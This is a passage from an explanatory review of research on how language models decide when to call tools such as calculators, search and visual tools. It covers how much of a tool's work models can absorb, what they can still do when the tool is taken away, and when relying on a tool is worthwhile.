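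The results were promising but less certain for ordinary question answering with search. On 250 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA that combine two facts, Qwen3-4B made 297 searches instead of 670, and its accuracy rose from 36.4% to 39.2%. On Natural Questions, searches fell by only 6% and accuracy dropped by 2.8 points. Sun and colleagues chose the best threshold for each dataset after seeing the test results, so these figures are somewhat optimistic.

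Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on the same kind of labels raised accuracy slightly, but it also raised tool calls from 0.94 to 1.00 per task. The 6,000 training examples gave a direct answer where the model had succeeded alone and a tool call where it had failed. Qian and colleagues' training did reduce calls, perhaps partly because their examples included a written reason for each choice. Their models had also made far more calls before training, so there were more to remove.

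### Do models misjudge their need or fail to act on it?

Sun and colleagues conclude that models know when they need a tool but don't act on it, while Zeng and colleagues conclude that models misperceive what they know. Neither experiment alone shows which conclusion is right. Zeng and colleagues counted calls, and a model could make a constant number of calls because it misjudges what it knows or because it calls out of habit despite judging correctly. Sun and colleagues showed that hidden states contain information about whether the model needs a tool, but not that the model uses this information as a judgement about its own ability.

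Some of the information may only reflect how hard a task looks. Multiplying numbers in the trillions is visibly harder than 20 + 20, and a probe could learn this without detecting anything about the model's knowledge. To check, Sun and colleagues trained another probe only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. At one threshold, it gave 82.2% accuracy with 0.47 calls per task, compared with 84.8% and 0.46 for the original probe. They acknowledge that the original may also rely on visible signs of difficulty. On the question-answering datasets, where difficulty is less visible, probes trained on each dataset had lower AUROC scores of 0.64 to 0.84.

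Sun and colleagues also asked Qwen3-4B directly whether it could solve each task without tools, and used the probability of "No" in place of the probe of its hidden states. At about 0.76 tool calls per task, accuracy was 87.1%, compared with 90.4% with the probe. The model's answers were therefore useful for judging whether it needed a tool, but less useful than its hidden states.

*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) scores models separately on recognising that they need a tool and on using one, and finds failures in both. When tasks required an outside tool, the main problem was action. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 left out required calls at rates of about 43% and 44%. When the models could do the work themselves, their judgement was often wrong too, and Qwen3-235B wrongly judged that it needed a tool at a rate of up to 92%. These results fit Sun and colleagues' explanation better for underuse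 and Zeng and colleagues' for overuse.

Models can also overuse tools when they are already confident. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) found that Qwen3-VL-8B often called a visual tool when it was already so confident in its answer that the result could hardly add anything. Some models kept calling tools until they reached their limit.

Habits from earlier training can also override a strong incentive. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen3 model that had already learned to write long reasoning. It rarely called the code interpreter at first, and its calls fell towards zero during reinforcement learning, even though the reward included a bonus of 0.1 per call. The model had made too few calls for the bonus to reinforce. When they fine-tuned the model on complete examples of tool use before reinforcement learning,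 it called the interpreter regularly.

These results suggest that a model's hidden states often contain useful cues about whether it needs a tool, but its calls depend only weakly on those cues. Ordinary training does little to strengthen this link. Fine-tuning examples usually reflect what another model or a person found necessary, and a reward based only on outcomes doesn't penalize needless calls. A call penalty discourages them, but the model still has to learn which cues predict that its own answer will be wrong.

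## What a model can still do when the tool is taken away

When a model sends every calculation to an interpreter, researchers can't tell from its answers whether it could do the calculations itself. To find out, they switch the tool off and test the model again.

Models that score the same with the tool may have different training histories. A model may never have learned the skill because it always relied on the tool, it may have had the skill and lost it, or it may have learned the skill while using the tool. A single test without the tool at the end of training can't distinguish these cases. A low score could mean that the model lost the skill or never had it, and a high score may only reflect what the model knew before training.

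Separating them takes tool-free tests at several points in training. It also takes a second model that starts from the same weights and trains on the same questions without the tool. With invented numbers, tool-free accuracy might look like this:

| Training | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 30% | 45% | 55% |
| With the tool, skill never learned | 30% | 31% | 30% |
| With the tool, skill learned and lost | 30% | 50% | 32% |
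| With the tool, skill learned alongside it | 30% | 46% | 57% |

All three tool-trained models might score 90% with the tool. Even the last row doesn't show that the model learned anything from the tool, because the model trained without the tool did almost as well. Ma and colleagues found this pattern with their zoom tool.

Researchers also need to count the tool calls a model writes while the tool is off. A model may be able to do the task unaided but fail because it keeps calling the tool and getting no result.

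### A calculator withdrawn during training

A small student project at Stanford produced this kind of failure with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on the number puzzle Countdown. The students fine-tuned the model on 4,900 solutions in which a larger model used a calculator, then applied 100 reinforcement learning updates. One version never had the calculator during these updates, and another always had it. For a third, the chance that the calculator worked in a given attempt fell steadily from 100% to zero over the first two-thirds of training.

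The table gives the share of single attempts that were right, and the share of puzzles solved at least once in eight attempts:

| Calculator in training | Off, one attempt | Off, eight attempts | On, one attempt | On, eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.368 | 0.602 | 0.484 | 0.615 |
| Always | 0.036 | 0.212 | 0.543 | 0.721 |
| Gradually withdrawn | 0.368 | 0.650 | 0.488 | 0.643 |

For the model trained with constant access to the calculator, the success rate without it fell to 0.036, a tenth of the other two models' rate. Much of this looks like habit, since the model wrote requests to the switched-off calculator in about two-thirds of its attempts. In one case it had to make 17 from 49, 41 and 73. It requested 73 − 49 − 41, then wrote "17" in more than 130 further requests until it ran out of room. The students interpret this as the model finding the right value but never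 giving the answer. However, 73 − 49 − 41 is −17, so the arithmetic was also wrong (49 + 41 − 73 would have worked).

Withdrawing the calculator gradually prevented the collapse. The model stopped writing requests when the calculator was off, and its average reward kept rising after the calculator was removed, from 0.420 to 0.485. But in all four columns its results are close to those of the model that never had a calculator, so there is little sign that it learned anything extra from having one.

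Constant access to the calculator did no harm when the models seldom called it. After a different round of fine-tuning, the models made at most 0.22 calls per attempt. When tested without the calculator, the version that had constant access scored 0.579, compared with 0.551 for the version that never had it.

The evidence is thin, with 50 test puzzles and one training run for each version. The scores also come from fully trained models, so they can't show whether the model with constant tool access lost the ability to do arithmetic or never developed it.

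### Losing search or code

Larger models can keep their earlier skills after training with tools. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters to use a search engine and Python. The reward depended only on the final answer, but they also trained a component called a critic to predict the chance of a right answer before and after each tool call. A call earned credit only if it raised that prediction. On questions the seven-billion-parameter model could answer from memory, it called tools 53% less often than a model trained with Jin and colleagues' search method.

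Kumar and colleagues then tested the trained models without tools. The larger model scored 91.4% on grade-school problems, compared with 91.6% before training, and the smaller model scored 85.6%, compared with 85.3%. Scores on MMLU, which tests many school and university subjects, also stayed within 0.3 points. So the models kept their skills, but practising with Python did not measurably improve their mathematics without it. The larger model had little room to improve on the grade-school problems, since it could already solve 97% of them in at least one of five tool-free attempts.

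A second test imitated a broken tool. The researchers chose 200 questions that the models could answer from memory, forced a search on each, and replaced the result:

| Search result | 7 billion, accuracy | 3 billion, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 85.5% | 77.5% |
| Empty | 83.0% | 74.0% |
| Passage about something else | 79.5% | 71.5% |
| Garbled text | 78.0% | 69.5% |

Useless text did more harm than no text. A search engine that is down may therefore be less of a problem than one that returns bad results, at least on questions the model can answer from memory.

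*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers took away a model's interpreter in the middle of a task. After the model had solved one step with a program, they left the program and its output in the context but allowed no more code to run. The model could revise its answer to the next step up to three times. Neither the old program nor the revisions helped much. A model can evidently have a working procedure in its context and still be unable to carry it out in words.

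### How much of a tool's work a model absorbs

*Tool-to-Self* (Cui, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tracked tool-free accuracy throughout GRPO training of the image-reading model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, both with and without visual tools. Both versions had the same starting weights and data, and each had four runs. The version trained with tools learned faster and reached a higher peak score (0.76 against 0.72), but later declined while the other kept improving.

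Cui and colleagues measured the benefit of the tools as accuracy with them minus accuracy without them. The benefit peaked at 0.064 after 125 updates and later fell to 0.036. The overall score was still rising as the benefit shrank, so tool-free accuracy must have been catching up. For instance, if accuracy with tools rose from 0.70 to 0.74, tool-free accuracy would have risen from 0.636 to 0.704. The researchers suggest that the model had absorbed part of what the tools did.

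A shrinking benefit from tools is weak evidence of internalization by itself, because reinforcement learning also improves tool-free accuracy in models that never see a tool. The researchers therefore introduced the internalization rate, which directly compares the tool-trained model with one trained without tools. It covers only repairable questions, which the original model gets wrong alone but right when given the tool's result. The rate is the share of these questions that the tool-trained model solves with its tools off but the other model does not.

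#### Which gains a model can absorb

A model of this kind usually shrinks an image before processing it, while a tool can work on the original. If shrinking blurs a house number beyond recognition, no amount of training will let the model read it. Cui and colleagues test for this as follows:

1. They shrink the image just as the model does, then enlarge it again. The lost detail doesn't come back.
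2. They run the tool on this degraded image.
3. If the tool's result still leads the model to the right answer, the evidence survived, and the tool was doing work that the model could in principle learn. They call such a question computation-bound.
4. If not, the tool was supplying information that the model never received.

On computation-bound questions, the internalization rate peaked at about 0.19 and then fell to 0.14. On the other questions, it stayed near 0.02, but it rose almost to the level of the computation-bound questions when the researchers gave the model larger versions of the images. The rate had been low because the images lacked detail, not because the questions were difficult.

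The contrast between 0.14 and 0.02 probably overstates how much the model learned from the tools, because the rate ignores questions that only the model trained without tools solves. Suppose two equally good models each solve 40% of a set of questions, independently of each other. The first will be right and the second wrong on 24% of the questions (0.4 × 0.6), giving a rate of 0.24 with no absorption. If each solves only 2%, as might happen when the detail is missing, the rate is about 0.02. Real models tend to solve the same questions, so chance would produce a rate below 0.24. A fair baseline would compare two runs that both trained without tools.

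#### Teaching the model to replace its tools

Ordinary training does not reward a model for keeping what it has learned, so Cui and colleagues designed a method that does. They used three tools: a text reader, a program that turns charts into tables, and an object finder that crops the image. They kept only questions where the evidence is still visible after the image is shrunk, and they enlarged the input image where that helped.

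Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on transcripts of tool use and included the tools' results in the loss. This is the opposite of masking, since the model learns to predict what the tool will return. During reinforcement learning, the chance that a call actually ran fell from 100% to zero over 500 of the 600 updates. When a call didn't run, the model had to write the result itself and continue from there. The real tool still ran out of the model's sight, and its output supplied two further signals:

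- **Matching results.** The reward was 1 for a right answer plus up to 0.5 for how closely the model's invented result resembled the real one.
- **Self-distillation.** A copy of the model that could see the real result served as a teacher. Training moved the model's next-token probabilities towards the copy's, but only if the copy answered correctly.

The table shows the effect of changing parts of the method. The scores are averages over 11 visual tests with no tools running, and the rates are for computation-bound questions:

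| Training | Average score | Internalization rate |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without tools | 70.8 | (reference) |
| Full method | 74.3 | 0.42 |
| Tool results left out of the fine-tuning loss | 71.5 | 0.18 |
| Neither matching reward nor self-distillation | 72.1 | 0.16 |
| Tools cut off all at once, after 250 updates | 72.5 | 0.27 |
| Charge per call instead of withdrawal | 71.9 | 0.13 |

These rates use the same reference model and questions, so luck affects them more evenly than it does the earlier contrast. Penalizing calls did no better than ordinary training with tools. Wang and colleagues present OTC-PO's penalty partly as a remedy for cognitive offloading, but this result suggests that discouraging calls doesn't by itself teach a model to do the tool's work.

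The finished model ran 3.6 times as fast as one that executes its tools. It still wrote tool requests, but then wrote the results itself. On V\*, a test of finding small details in images, it scored 85.2, compared with 73.3 for a model trained with GRPO and no tools. Part of that gap arose because GRPO had lowered the original model's score from 78.5. The best model that ran real tools scored 88.2, which fits the finding that some details are lost when images are shrunk.

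### Training tool results into the weights

Another approach is to rewrite successful tool use as ordinary reasoning and train on that. In *SpatialCLI*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with tools that locate objects, trace their outlines, and estimate distance and orientation. To find the farthest of three teddy bears, a model might locate all three and then request their distances. After each call, a language model described the result without seeing the correct answer, which made it harder for the model to invent evidence that fit the answer. A second pass, with access to the answer, condensed these descriptions into one chain of reasoning.

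They trained Qwen3-VL-8B on this rewritten reasoning, on the original transcripts with calls, or on both, and tested it on their own set of 516 questions:

| Training | Score without tools | Score with tools |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 66.5 |
| Transcripts with calls | 42.2 | 89.0 |
| Rewritten reasoning | 71.1 | 62.6 |
| Both | 72.7 | 91.3 |

Training the model to use tools raised its score by 22.5 points when it had the tools, but by only 6.9 points when it didn't. A model trained by reinforcement learning without tools scored 52.7 on tool-free questions, so the model trained only on tool calls had not learned skills it could have learned. Training on text both with and without tool calls gave the best scores in both conditions.

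Zhou and colleagues built and checked the questions with specialist models similar to the tools, which may favour a model that has learned from those tools. But the score without tools also rose from 29.3 to 73.8 on MindCube, an existing test of spatial reasoning.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Tool Knowledge into Language Models via Back-Translated Traces*, applied the idea to algebra. In one of their examples, a solver program returns the centre of a circle from two equations:

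$$x^2 + y^2 = 16, \qquad (x-2)^2 + y^2 = 16$$

The transcript shows only the answer, $x = 1$ and $y = \pm\sqrt{15}$, so a language model writes out the missing work: subtracting the equations gives $x^2 = (x-2)^2$, so $x = 1$, and then $y^2 = 15$. Another model checks that this agrees with the solver's output. Huang and colleagues produced 11,600 solutions this way and report that fine-tuning a small model on them improved its results on competition mathematics without tools.

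Search results are harder to absorb, because they often contain only separate facts and no method to learn. In *R1-Searcher++*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) mask retrieved passages during reinforcement learning, as most developers do. But they also have a second model rewrite correct attempts as reasoning that states the facts without a search, and they train on this text too. Their model searched 42.9% less often than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. This drop doesn't show how much the model remembered, because training also rewarded the correct attempts that used the fewest searches. Testing the model with search switched off, on facts that came up in training, would separate the effect of memory from that of the reward.

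*Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) lists this work beside SSRL, the self-search training described earlier. "Internalization" can also mean something narrower. *TInR* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a tool's documentation into the model's weights, which shortens the prompt, but the model still depends on the tool as much as before.

### Why some models become dependent and others don't

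The kind of help a tool supplies limits what a model can absorb, but that limit doesn't explain the student project's collapse. The same small model learned to solve more than a third of the puzzles without a calculator, so it could do some of the calculator's work itself.

More likely, training never rewarded the model for solving a puzzle alone. If a model calls its calculator in nearly every attempt, most groups contain no attempt without a call, so training rarely has an unaided attempt to reinforce. Gradually withdrawing the tool creates such attempts. Kumar and colleagues' critic gives a model no extra credit for a call when the model's memory is good enough. *SAAS* (2026) includes attempts with search disabled and compares them with ordinary ones to find the questions a model can answer alone.

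A model that calls its tool only occasionally gets this practice anyway. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, a visual model used a zoom tool in about 20% of its early attempts and later stopped using it. An otherwise identical model that was never allowed to zoom scored 58.1%, and the model that had zoomed early on scored 1.1 points higher. The tool may have helped it learn, though the difference is small.

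Model size may also matter, since a small model has less skill to fall back on. Without tools, Zhou and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter model scored 76.3 and their eight-billion-parameter model scored 72.7, though the two scored almost the same with tools. But the larger model came from a newer family and started 11 points ahead. Size alone can't explain the student project's results either, because the same half-billion-parameter model kept its skill when its habit of calling tools was weak.

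### When dependence matters

For an operator whose tool nearly always works, a dependent model can be the better choice. In the student project, the model with constant access solved 0.543 of the puzzles with the calculator and 0.036 without it, while the model trained by gradual withdrawal solved 0.488 and 0.368. If the calculator works a share $u$ of the time, the dependent model solves more puzzles overall when

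$$0.543u + 0.036(1-u) > 0.488u + 0.368(1-u)$$

which is true when $u$ is above about 86%. Few operators would accept a calculator that fails one time in seven. The average hides how the failures are distributed, though. During an outage the dependent model fails on almost everything at once, which a hospital or a factory may be unable to tolerate however rare outages are. On a device with no connection, $u$ is zero for any online tool, and only the tool-free score counts.

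Dependence is also risky when the model has to check a tool's output. If a mistake in the request made an interpreter return 2,982,571 for 4,738 × 6,295, a model that could estimate 5,000 × 6,000 as 30 million could reject the result as ten times too small. Models don't reliably make such checks. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) tested models on 1,679 competition problems where Python helps but can't supply the whole solution. Even when the code was correct, the models often gave its output in place of an argument. Their reasoning became less coherent the more they called the tool, and their errors shifted from arithmetic to logic and unjustified assumptions. Training models to treat the output as supporting evidence improved both their answers and their reasoning.

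Where none of these risks applies, it is reasonable to leave the work to the tool. A model doesn't need to multiply 15-digit numbers from its weights if it can write the request correctly and recognise an answer of the wrong size. It also doesn't need to memorize a catalogue that changes every week. If a model can work with or without tools, the operator can choose for each task. Using tools raised the accuracy of Zhou and colleagues' eight-billion-parameter model by 18.6 points, but it also raised token use from about 274 to 2,480 per question.
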